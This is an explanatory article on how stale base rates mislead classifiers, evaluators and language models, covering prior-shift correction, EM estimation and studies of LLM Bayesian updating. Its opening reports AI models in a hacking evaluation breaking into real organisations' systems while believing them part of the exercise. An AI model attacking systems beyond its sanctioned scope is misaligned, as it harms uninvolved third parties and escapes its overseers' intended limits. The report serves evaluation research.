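# Default priors carried over from one deployment regime to the next, by AI models and by their evaluators

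## Base rates, priors and changes of regime

A default prior is the probability that a person or machine assigns to a claim when nothing in the case at hand suggests a different one. Language models acquire defaults in training, such as assumptions about what year it is, which formula usually applies, and whether they are being tested. The people and programs that evaluate these models also have defaults, such as an error rate measured on last year's traffic. Both kinds of default can persist after the conditions that produced them have changed.

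In 2026, three models from the AI company Anthropic were working through hacking exercises when their search took them onto the open internet. They broke into the systems of real organisations and, for most of each run, treated those systems as part of the exercise. The evaluators had made a similar mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises knew that the test machines had a live connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident.

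This example may involve more than a prior carried over from training. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the belief may not have come from training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names motivated reasoning as a cause, meaning roughly reasoning that favours a conclusion that lets the task continue. Still, both parties relied on something that is usually true of such exercises, and both needed a way to tell that it was false this time. When should a model or its evaluator stop trusting what was usually true before?

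### A prior and a piece of evidence

The base rate of something is how often it occurs in a given population of cases. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing the evidence of the case at hand. A regime is a period of use in which the kinds of cases, their frequencies and the rules that apply stay roughly the same. Because a prior is someone's judgment, it can differ from the base rate, and it tends to do so when the regime changes.

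Suppose a filter guards an AI model against harmful requests by scoring every incoming request and flagging those that score above a threshold. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the filter might flag 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and leave 95% of the harmless ones alone (its specificity). Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is then 5%. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged request is harmful is therefore 90/585, or about 15%. Most flagged requests are harmless, even though the filter is fairly accurate, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

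Bayes' rule gives the same answer in fewer steps when it is written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) write the rule as O = Q × R, where Q is the prior odds, O is the odds after the evidence, and R is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. Harmful requests are flagged 90% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time, so R for a flag is 18. Prior odds of 1 to 99 that a request is harmful become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%.

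Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after the flag = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

−1.7 = −4.6 + 2.9

On this scale, the logarithm of p/(1−p), each piece of evidence shifts the prior by a fixed amount. A flag from a second, independent filter of the same quality would add another 2.9 and bring the probability to 77%. An error in the prior produces an error of the same size in the final value on this scale, whatever the evidence.

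### Three ways for conditions to change

Let X be a request and Y its correct label, harmful or harmless. In label shift, also called prior shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of requests within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose the filter moves from a service for paying businesses to a free public one, where 1 request in 10 is harmful. A flag still adds 2.9 to the log-odds that a request is harmful, but the prior log-odds are now −2.2. The total is 0.7, so two in three flagged requests are harmful. A reviewer who keeps the old prior will still treat each flagged request as 15% likely to be harmful, and will approve many requests that the service should block.

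Label shift comes more often from builders over-representing the rare class in the training data than from a change in the world, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021), a review of medical prediction. If half of the filter's training examples were harmful, the prior built into its probabilities is 50%, and it will rate a flag as 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 15%. Anyone who knows the real base rate can correct this with Bayes' rule, without retraining.

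In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) measured the error that results when the base rate changes and a classifier is not adjusted for it. They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 Amazon product reviews, then estimated the share of favourable reviews in new samples by counting those the classifier labelled favourable. The estimate was off by 3.5 percentage points on average when the share had stayed the same, and by about 17 points when it had changed by 50. A method that re-estimates the base rate from the new, unlabelled reviews kept the average error below 3 points for the same change.

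In covariate shift, the distribution of requests, P(X), changes, but the relation between a request and its right answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the filter's old traffic was chat, with 0.5% of it harmful, and 20% was coding requests, with 3% harmful, which gives the overall base rate of 1%. If the mix reverses, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, although neither kind of request has become more dangerous. An evaluator who carried over the 1% average now has the wrong prior, unlike one who carried over the two separate rates.

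Whether the filter itself gets worse depends on how good it was. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull note in *Shift Happens* (2021) that covariate shift does not change the correct probabilities, so only a classifier that had not fully learned them can get worse. The standard remedy is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new population. Dockès and colleagues tried it on UK Biobank, a large British health study, by predicting who smoked among participants of a different age from those in the training set. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but hurt a more flexible one, which did better without it.

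A higher base rate does not prove label shift. If the harmful share has grown only because more people are asking for help with breaking into computers, the mix of harmful requests has changed too. The filter's old sensitivity, which was an average over all kinds of harmful request, is then out of date along with the old prior. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift. Their example comes from marine biology, where a rise in a broad group of plankton is often a rise in just one of its species.

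Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, an operator may revise its rules so that requests for working exploit code (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) now count as harmful. The traffic may be identical to last week's, in which case inspecting it won't reveal the change. The old prior is accurate only for the old definition of harmful, and the likelihood ratio is out of date too, so adjusting the base rate can't fix the problem. González and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs further training, possibly with new labelled examples.

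Sometimes there is no way to decide whether a concept has shifted. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new inputs do not cover the same range. If the old data contain only English requests, they don't determine what the old answer to a Swahili request would have been, so there is nothing to compare the new answer with.

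### Where the defaults come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. Over many examples, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. When a prompt leaves a question open, these learned frequencies act as a default prior. Researchers have to infer such priors from the model's behaviour, because nobody writes them down. The text also stops at a training cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing, and a model that has to guess the year will lean on the years discussed in its text. Post-training changes the frequencies again as it turns the text predictor into an assistant through example dialogues, preference training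 and reinforcement learning. Many post-training tasks are artificial exercises with automatic scoring, from which a model can learn a prior that a new task is also an exercise. This prior bears on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test.

Evaluators usually get their defaults from a set of labelled cases, on which they choose a threshold or measure an error rate. González and colleagues point out that when the base rate shifts between two samples, a classifier's stated probabilities cannot in general match the observed frequencies in both, so a good match in the first does not guarantee one in the second. Other defaults come from earlier models. If a judge (a person or language model that labels another model's outputs) proved accurate on one generation of models, evaluators may keep using its error rates for the next. The remaining defaults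 come from habit. Most of the environments in which Anthropic tests hacking skills have no internet connection, so its staff reasonably expected there to be none, but they had not verified this in the case that mattered.

### When keeping the default is right

González and colleagues observe that estimating a base rate would be trivial if conditions never changed, because one could report the figure from the training data. An evaluator with no sign of change should do just that, and a weak sign should move the estimate very little. Suppose that in any given week there is a 2% chance that the harmful share of the filter's traffic has risen from 1% to 10%. The filter flags 5.85% of all requests under the old regime and 13.5% under the new one. On Monday it flags 3 of the first 20 requests. This 15% rate is higher than expected under either regime, but the likelihood ratio in favour of a change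 is only 2.9. That raises the probability of a change from 2% to about 6%, so the old base rate is still much more likely to be correct.

If the filter flags 30 of the first 200 requests, still 15%, the likelihood ratio exceeds 40,000 and the probability of a change is above 99%. It would be a mistake to keep the old figure after those 200 requests, or not to count how many were flagged.

The same arithmetic applies to a model inside a test network. One realistic-looking machine is weak evidence that the network is real because, as Anthropic points out, people who build such exercises commonly include realistic details. A 6% chance that the target belongs to a real company means that it probably doesn't, but that chance is still high enough to justify checking before attacking.

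### Two opposite errors

People can give an old base rate too much weight or ignore base rates altogether, and psychologists have documented both errors. Kahneman and Tversky gave 171 people short personality sketches and asked how probable it was that each man was an engineer. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Since both groups saw the same sketches, the likelihood ratio cancels out, and Bayes' rule requires their odds to differ by a factor of (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44, whatever the sketches contained. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. With no sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. With a sketch written to be uninformative, the median was 50% in both groups, so worthless evidence led people to ignore a prior they were able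 to use. Edwards had reported the opposite error, which he called conservatism, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968). He found that people revise their opinions in an orderly way and in the right direction, but too little, so that they need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. He attributed most of this to difficulty combining observations, since people understood each one well enough on its own.

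The two findings are compatible. Put a weight on each term of the sum:

log-odds after = a × log-odds before + b × log of the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. Base-rate neglect means that a, the weight on the prior, is below 1 (the engineer averages, taken at face value, imply about 0.1). Conservatism means that b, the weight on the new information, is below 1 (between 0.2 and 0.5 on Edwards's figures). Both weights can be too small at once, and *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) concludes from a review and meta-analysis of the experiments that people do underweight both.

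Carrying over a prior is a different error from base-rate neglect or conservatism. A model or evaluator can give the prior and the evidence the correct weights but use a prior from another regime. Conservatism helps to keep the old prior in place when the underweighted evidence is about the regime. Base-rate neglect protects against the error, since an outdated base rate cannot mislead someone who ignores base rates. The usual advice for correcting neglect, to take base rates more seriously, will therefore make matters worse for an evaluator whose base rate is out of date.

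In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, a 2005 paper reporting three experiments, Massey and Wu hypothesized that people respond mainly to the signals they see and only secondarily to the system that produces them, including how often it changes. A later brain-imaging experiment, also titled *Detecting Regime Shifts*, found the pattern this predicts. People overreacted mostly when signals were noisy and change was rare, and they underreacted, holding on to old beliefs too long, when signals were precise and change was common. These results suggest that an evaluator who resolves to be quicker to see change in general would underreact less but raise more false alarms in stable periods.

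## How a changed base rate makes a sound classifier wrong

After label shift, Bayes' rule can correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining. The correction takes one line of algebra and changes the score at which the classifier should flag a case. It requires the new base rate, which evaluators often have to estimate from unlabelled cases.

### Replacing the old prior

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a classifier learned in training are the old prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the input. The correct odds in the new population are the new prior odds times the same likelihood ratio, because that ratio depends only on how each class looks. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

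new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Half of the filter's training examples were harmful, so the prior odds of harm were 1. Where the filter is used, 1 request in 100 is harmful, so the prior odds are 1/99. A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 under the training prior. Under the new prior those odds become 4/99, a probability of about 3.9%. A request needs a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 under the training prior, to have an even chance of being harmful.

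| Raw score (trained at 50%) | Meaning at a 10% base rate | Meaning at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that builders who don't yet know the base rate can train on equal numbers of each class and convert the probabilities later. With more than two classes, the rule is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.

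The correction never changes the order of two scores, so it has no effect on AUROC, a common measure of classifiers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A classifier can therefore have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are wrong for the population.

In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on a competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. About 5% of the training images showed cancerous or precancerous tissue, but the organisers scored the entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to 1 abnormal one, to match routine check-ups. Several of the 11 entries ranked the images well. When the entries were set to catch 90% of the abnormal images,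 though, the organisers describe the share of correct alarms as low for most of them. At that ratio and detection rate, at least half of the alarms are correct only if the false-positive rate is 0.9% or lower.

### From a probability to a decision

A correct probability still doesn't settle whether to flag a request, because the two possible errors may differ in cost. Let p be the corrected probability that a request is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

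p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. In Elkan's example, a bank is right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would cost so much.

This threshold applies to corrected probabilities. A team that sets a threshold on raw scores needs a different number, which comes from combining the two formulas:

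odds at the raw threshold = (false-alarm cost / miss cost) × (old prior odds / new prior odds)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the classifier's raw score should be 0.2 when half the requests are harmful and 0.96 when 1% are. If the threshold stays at 0.2 after the base rate falls to 1%, the filter will flag requests with as low as a 0.25% chance of being harmful. Nobody chose that policy, which makes sense only if one miss is as bad as 396 false alarms. The old threshold depended on both a base rate and a judgment about how bad each error is, and neither can be recovered from the number 0.2 alone.

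The opposite move is more dangerous. Suppose a team trains the filter at a base rate of 1%, sets the threshold at 0.2 using the same weighting of errors, and then moves it to a service where 10% of requests are harmful. A raw score of 0.2 now means a 73% chance that the request is harmful, and the threshold should be 0.022. With the old threshold, the filter will let through every request that scores between 0.022 and 0.2, all of which it should block.

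When some errors are worse than others, builders often change the mix of classes in the training data to compensate. Elkan argued that this has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommended training on the data as they are and calculating each decision from the classifier's probability estimates.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

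So far the new base rate has been a given. Often the only information about it is a pile of new, unlabelled cases. The oldest way to use them starts from the share of cases that the classifier flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). The same formula can correct a reported failure rate for a judge's mistakes, but sampling error can produce estimates below 0% or above 100%. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) give the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and assigns every case in a new sample to the first. The formula then puts the share of the second class at −33%. They avoid this by choosing, from the possible base rates, the one that makes the observed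 counts most likely.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of just its predicted labels. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating something when part of the data is missing, in this case the true labels.

1. Take the training base rate as the first guess.
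2. Correct every score as if the guess were the true base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

This works because correct probabilities, averaged over a whole population, equal its base rate. The true base rate is therefore a fixed point, a value that step 3 returns unchanged.

A hypothetical filter, trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, gives only two scores. It gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Among 1,000 new requests, 100 are harmful, but the evaluator doesn't know that. The filter gives 0.9 to 180 requests (90 harmful and 90 harmless) and 0.1 to the other 820.

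| Round | Guess | A score of 0.9 means | A score of 0.1 means | Average, the next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 63.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| At the end | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

The eighth round gives 10.2%. The evaluator now has the right base rate and a corrected probability for each request, without having labelled any.

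In an experiment with artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the older formula. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achievable with the true base rate. On a set of diabetes records, the correction raised accuracy more, from 67.4% to 76.3%. When the base rate hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy very slightly, so they advise testing for a change first.

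They also warned that the iteration might stop at a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best. Du Plessis and Sugiyama (2012) showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching* that this cannot happen. EM in effect mixes the old classes in different proportions until the mixture matches the new inputs as closely as possible, and this problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall. Tasche (2017) found in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that under label shift EM recovers the exact base rate when given the whole population. This was not true of CDE-Iterate, a method that counts predicted labels in each round instead of averaging probabilities.

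Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) return to counting in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. They first count the predicted labels of the cases on which the classifier is most confident. They then take the remaining cases in descending order of confidence, correct each score with the running count, and add the resulting label to the count. A final pass corrects all the scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method's squared error in a typical test was about half of EM's (0.00057 against 0.00123), provided they first recalibrated the scores with a separate adjustment for each class. With a simpler recalibration on handwritten digits, the method did slightly worse than EM.

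The variant relies on the classifier being nearly always right when it is confident, which the two-score filter above is not. Counting the filter's labels gives an estimate of 18%. At that base rate, a score of 0.9 still means harm is more likely than not, so no label changes and the estimate stays at 18%.

### Where the estimate fails

EM assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If the two-score filter were overconfident and gave 0.99 and 0.01 to the same requests, EM would estimate 17.3% instead of 10%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that after temperature scaling, the average prediction for a class still differed systematically from the share of cases in that class,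 even on new data from the same distribution. Adding a correction for each class deals with this bias.

Recalibrating the scores can matter more than the choice of estimator. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests with extreme shifts that Zhang and colleagues ran, recalibrating with temperature scaling plus a correction for each class cut EM's squared error from 0.0141 to 0.0032. The same change cut the error of a method built on the older formula only from 0.0053 to 0.0047. An evaluator who can't recalibrate is probably better off with the older formula.

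A change in how one class looks is harder to correct for. Suppose that people sending harmful requests learn to disguise them, so that the two-score filter gives only 60% of those requests a score of 0.9. The base rate is still 10%. The filter now gives 0.9 to 150 of the 1,000 requests, and EM estimates that 6.25% are harmful. The evaluator's estimate falls just as the filter starts to miss more harmful requests, and using that estimate to correct the scores makes the filter even more lenient.

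The scores don't reveal this, because a base rate of 6.25% would also produce 150 high scores. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) makes a related, more general point. Each EM estimate of the label frequencies corresponds to both an approximate solution under label shift and an exact fit to the new inputs under a broader kind of shift. A good fit is therefore not evidence that only the base rate has changed. Labelling even a modest random sample of new cases would provide evidence for or against that.

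Heavy overlap between the classes makes the base-rate estimate noisy. With the original two-score filter and 1,000 requests, the estimate of a 10% base rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With a filter that is right only 55% of the time and gives scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error would be about 16 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take more than 100 times as many requests.

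The base rate of a rare class is hard to estimate even with a good classifier. At a true base rate of 1%, the original filter's estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is larger than the base rate itself. And if the filter's false-positive rate is really 11% rather than 10%, the older formula will return 2.2% however many requests there are. In *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) count rare events in videos of living cells, and they therefore reject the simple confidence interval for a proportion. They repeatedly resample both the training data and the new data, retrain the classifier and estimate the base rate again, so that the interval includes the classifier's own uncertainty.

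Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether correcting a classifier improves its decisions at all. Under extreme shifts, correction raised accuracy slightly but sharply lowered average recall, the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes. Under milder shifts, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers don't reliably help. But the fall in recall is less damaging than it looks, because average recall gives a class with five cases the same weight as one with five thousand, so a single miss in the smaller class lowers it far more. The corrected classifier treated all errors as equally serious, and by that standard it was right to miss more cases in the rare classes. Someone who cares about those classes should give errors on them more weight and keep the base rate accurate.

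### Perfect on one dataset, near chance on another

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five kinds of classifier to recognise chronic kidney disease. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. All five classifiers reached an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 patients held back for testing. Eniolade then applied them to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom (23.7%) had the disease, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from at most 0.022 after recalibration to between 0.68 and 0.76.

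The lower prevalence in the new population can't by itself explain why the classifiers failed, although this looks like a case of a carried-over prior and Eniolade names prevalence as the most direct cause of the calibration error. A change in prevalence alone (label shift) leaves AUROC unchanged, apart from sampling error, so it can't explain why the classifiers stopped being able to rank patients. It is also too small to explain the calibration error. If only the prevalence had changed, the worst case would be a well-calibrated classifier with no information, which would give every patient the old base rate of 62.5%. Its calibration error would be 0.39, while the observed errors were 0.68 or more.

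The results look more like those of classifiers that called almost everyone ill. A model certain that all 97 patients have the disease would have a calibration error of 0.763, because only 23.7% have it. The logistic regression model's error was 0.761. Correcting the prior would barely have helped, since it would have lowered a stated probability of 99% only to 95%.

The datasets also differed in other ways. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data, which carry no information about the individual patient. The Boston labels came from a formula for kidney function, while the Indian dataset came with its own diagnoses, so the labels may not have meant the same thing. Eniolade also suspects the Indian data were too easy to classify, and that the classifiers learned boundaries that worked only there.

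The Boston set is a 100-patient demonstration sample that its publishers released for testing software. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, and says it doesn't estimate how the classifiers would perform in any real clinic. With 23 cases, the size of the calibration error is uncertain, but a fall in AUROC from 1.00 to about 0.5 is much too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who sees a similar collapse can start with an easy check, measuring AUROC on a few labelled cases. A new prior may be all the classifier needs if it still ranks cases well, but adjusting the base rate can't fix a classifier that has lost that ability.

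### Sites with different base rates and costs

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer than most, because specialist clinics and general practices use the same tests. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical image classification tasks, recommends that each new site first estimate its own prevalence, then recalibrate the scores, then set the decision rule, and finally choose a performance measure that reflects the new prevalence.

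The last step matters because a score can change when the classifier hasn't. In the study's example, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.70 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of accuracy, when half the cases are malignant, but 0.56 when 10% are. A hospital comparing those two scores might conclude that the classifier had deteriorated.

When a site knows its prevalence only roughly, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts set a lower and an upper bound, and that evaluators average the classifier's performance over that range, weighting each error by how serious it is. The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds because the prevalence of a disease can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more.

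The bounds also show where calibration matters. If the filter trained at 50% has a new base rate somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right raw threshold is between 0.925 and 0.980. Calibration around 0.5 doesn't affect any decision, so an evaluator who can label only a few cases should choose requests that score in or near that range.

Flores and colleagues tried their approach on predictions of death in intensive care, using a public subset of American hospital records. AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients. When they split performance into parts, they found that the scores separated deaths from survivals better among African American patients but were badly miscalibrated for them, while miscalibration barely reduced performance for white patients. The subset contains too few African American patients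 to say whether this holds in the full data. Their method also treats misclassification costs as fixed and needs bounds on prevalence from experts, surveys or earlier estimates, any of which may date from a previous regime.

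## How language models weigh learned frequencies against what the prompt says

An evaluator who knows the new base rate can correct a classifier's scores with a simple formula. People who use a language model as the judge usually state the base rate in the prompt instead, and the model may give it too little or too much weight. Researchers can measure this weight by changing the stated rate and seeing how much the answer changes.

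### Measuring the weight of a stated base rate

Suppose a prompt asks whether an AI wrote a certain text and says that AI wrote 20% of the texts in the collection. A second prompt asks about the same text but gives the share as 80%. The evidence in the text is the same both times, so Bayes' rule requires the log-odds of "AI" to rise by exactly the change in the prior log-odds:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77

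The weight the model gave the stated base rate is the observed shift divided by 2.77. A weight of 1 is ideal, a weight below 1 is conservative because the answer moved too little, and a weight above 1 is an overreaction. The strength of the evidence in the text cancels out, as it did for Kahneman and Tversky's two groups, whose answers implied a weight of about 0.1.

A low ratio has more than one possible cause because a model already has a learned prior about how common AI text is. The low ratio is base-rate neglect if the stated rate counts as the prior, but conservatism in Edwards's sense if the stated rate counts as new evidence against the learned prior. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in people, who may revise too little because they overweight the prior or because they underweight the evidence.

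### Six models before and after post-training

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test on six open-weight base models, which have only been pretrained, and on their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with some written by each. Laubrock compared the probabilities each model gave to the German words for "AI" and "human" as its next word, so no model could reason before answering.

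The table gives the ratio of the observed shift to the required one.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.15 | 2.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 3.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 1.94 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 1.32 |

When the stated share of AI-written texts changed, the base models moved by 6% to 51% of the required amount, and five of the six post-trained models moved by more than the required amount. For example, if a text's features favour neither a human nor an AI author and the stated AI share is 90%, the right answer is a 90% chance that an AI wrote it. The base models' ratios give answers between 53% and 75%, and the ratios of the five overreacting models give 95% to more than 99.9%. Laubrock tested shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, so this example assumes that the ratios also hold at 90%.

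The post-trained models also responded unevenly from text to text. An ideal observer's log-odds shift by the same amount for every text. The base models came close to that, with a standard deviation between texts of at most 0.33, but after post-training it reached 3.14 in one condition, more than the entire required shift. A user could in principle compensate for a base model by exaggerating the stated base rate, but no single adjustment would work for a model that varies this much. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the base-rate sentence less as a prior and more as a hint about which answer the prompt expects.

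Laubrock adds two qualifications. First, post-training made the models respond more strongly to the texts as well as to the stated base rate. A model that gave both three times the ideal weight would still land on the same side of 50% as an ideal observer, and only its confidence would be wrong. Measured against the spread of each model's own judgments, the base rate gained weight in five of the six families. Second, the results depend partly on how the base rate is worded. When Laubrock reworded the sentence to name the human share first, this relative weight rose in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2. The rewording also reduced the overreaction in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, cutting its ratio from 3.84 to 2.03.

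The ratio is also an idealisation for base models. It treats the log-odds of two words as the model's probability, but base models put only about half of their probability on those two words.

A ratio of 1 is also not always the right target. Laubrock points out that giving a stated base rate less weight can be reasonable when the environment changes. A prompt written for last year's traffic may state last year's base rate, and a model that followed it exactly would repeat the writer's error.

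### How many coin flips outweigh a bad prior

A prompt can also show cases instead of stating a rate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on small open-weight models. They first asked for the result of a coin flip in 50 phrasings, with no other information, and every model favoured heads. They then stated how often the coin landed heads. The models without instruction tuning, a form of post-training, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. The instruction-tuned models followed the stated rate slightly better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

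Showing the models a series of flips worked better. Three flips considerably improved the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, although after 100 they still did not fully match the coin's probabilities. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models updated in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the remaining error came from their poor priors.

How many flips it takes to outweigh a bad prior depends on how firmly the model holds it. The usual way to express this is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary flips, s. Suppose the prior is 70% heads and the model then sees n real flips, of which 20% are heads. The estimate becomes

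(0.7 × s + 0.2 × n) / (s + n)

If the prior is worth 10 flips, then 10 real flips count as much as the prior and bring the estimated chance of heads to 45%. Seven flips are enough to make tails the more likely result, but getting within 5 percentage points of the true rate takes 90. A handful of examples can therefore change which answer a model rates most likely while the probability it assigns is still far off, and a test that records only the top answer would miss the remaining error.

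This formula counts every flip equally, but the models did not. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips. The models' predictions best matched those of a Bayesian observer who multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor γ at each new flip. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. With a constant discount, the total weight of past evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about 11 flips for the highest value and fewer than 2 for the lowest.

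Such a short memory helps when the regime changes, because the old prior fades within a few observations, but in a stable regime it keeps estimates noisy. With the value fitted to Llama-3.1-8B (0.88), the estimate for a fair coin would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, however many flips the model had seen. This may partly explain why 100 flips were not enough. Gupta and colleagues fitted three models both with and without instruction tuning, which shortened the memory of two and lengthened that of the third.

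### The same evidence in another form

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured directly how many flips a belief is worth. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about 64 flips of a coin. Some prompts listed the flips in order and others gave only the totals for heads and tails. They then added 16 new flips and compared how far the final prediction depended on the old share of heads and on the new one:

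weight in flips = 16 × (effect of the old share / effect of the new share)

For a Bayesian observer, the ratio of the two effects is 64 to 16, so the weight is 64 whether the prompt lists the flips or gives the totals. For the models, the weight was between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the flips, and between 9 and 151 when it gave the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 for either kind of prompt.

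Li and colleagues also found that the type of question affects which evidence a model uses, which helps to explain why the models of Gupta and colleagues ignored a stated bias. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next flip as a continuation of the text, its probability followed a list of flips fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement) and a stated rate hardly at all (0.01). When the three smallest models were asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips, their answers mostly followed a stated rate or a total (slopes of 0.5 or more) and responded much less to the list (0.02 to 0.32). A model that appears to ignore a base rate in one test may therefore use it when asked a different question.

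### When the likely answer is not the correct one

A prior is appropriate when predicting a coin flip, but it should have no effect on a task with exactly one right answer, such as counting letters. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that priors often do affect how language models perform on such tasks. They found that the models decode a simple cipher better when the hidden message is a common string than when it is rare, even though the steps are the same.

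Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied this effect in Llama 3 8B. In one example, the model correctly decodes all seven letters of the word "infidel" but then answers "infield".

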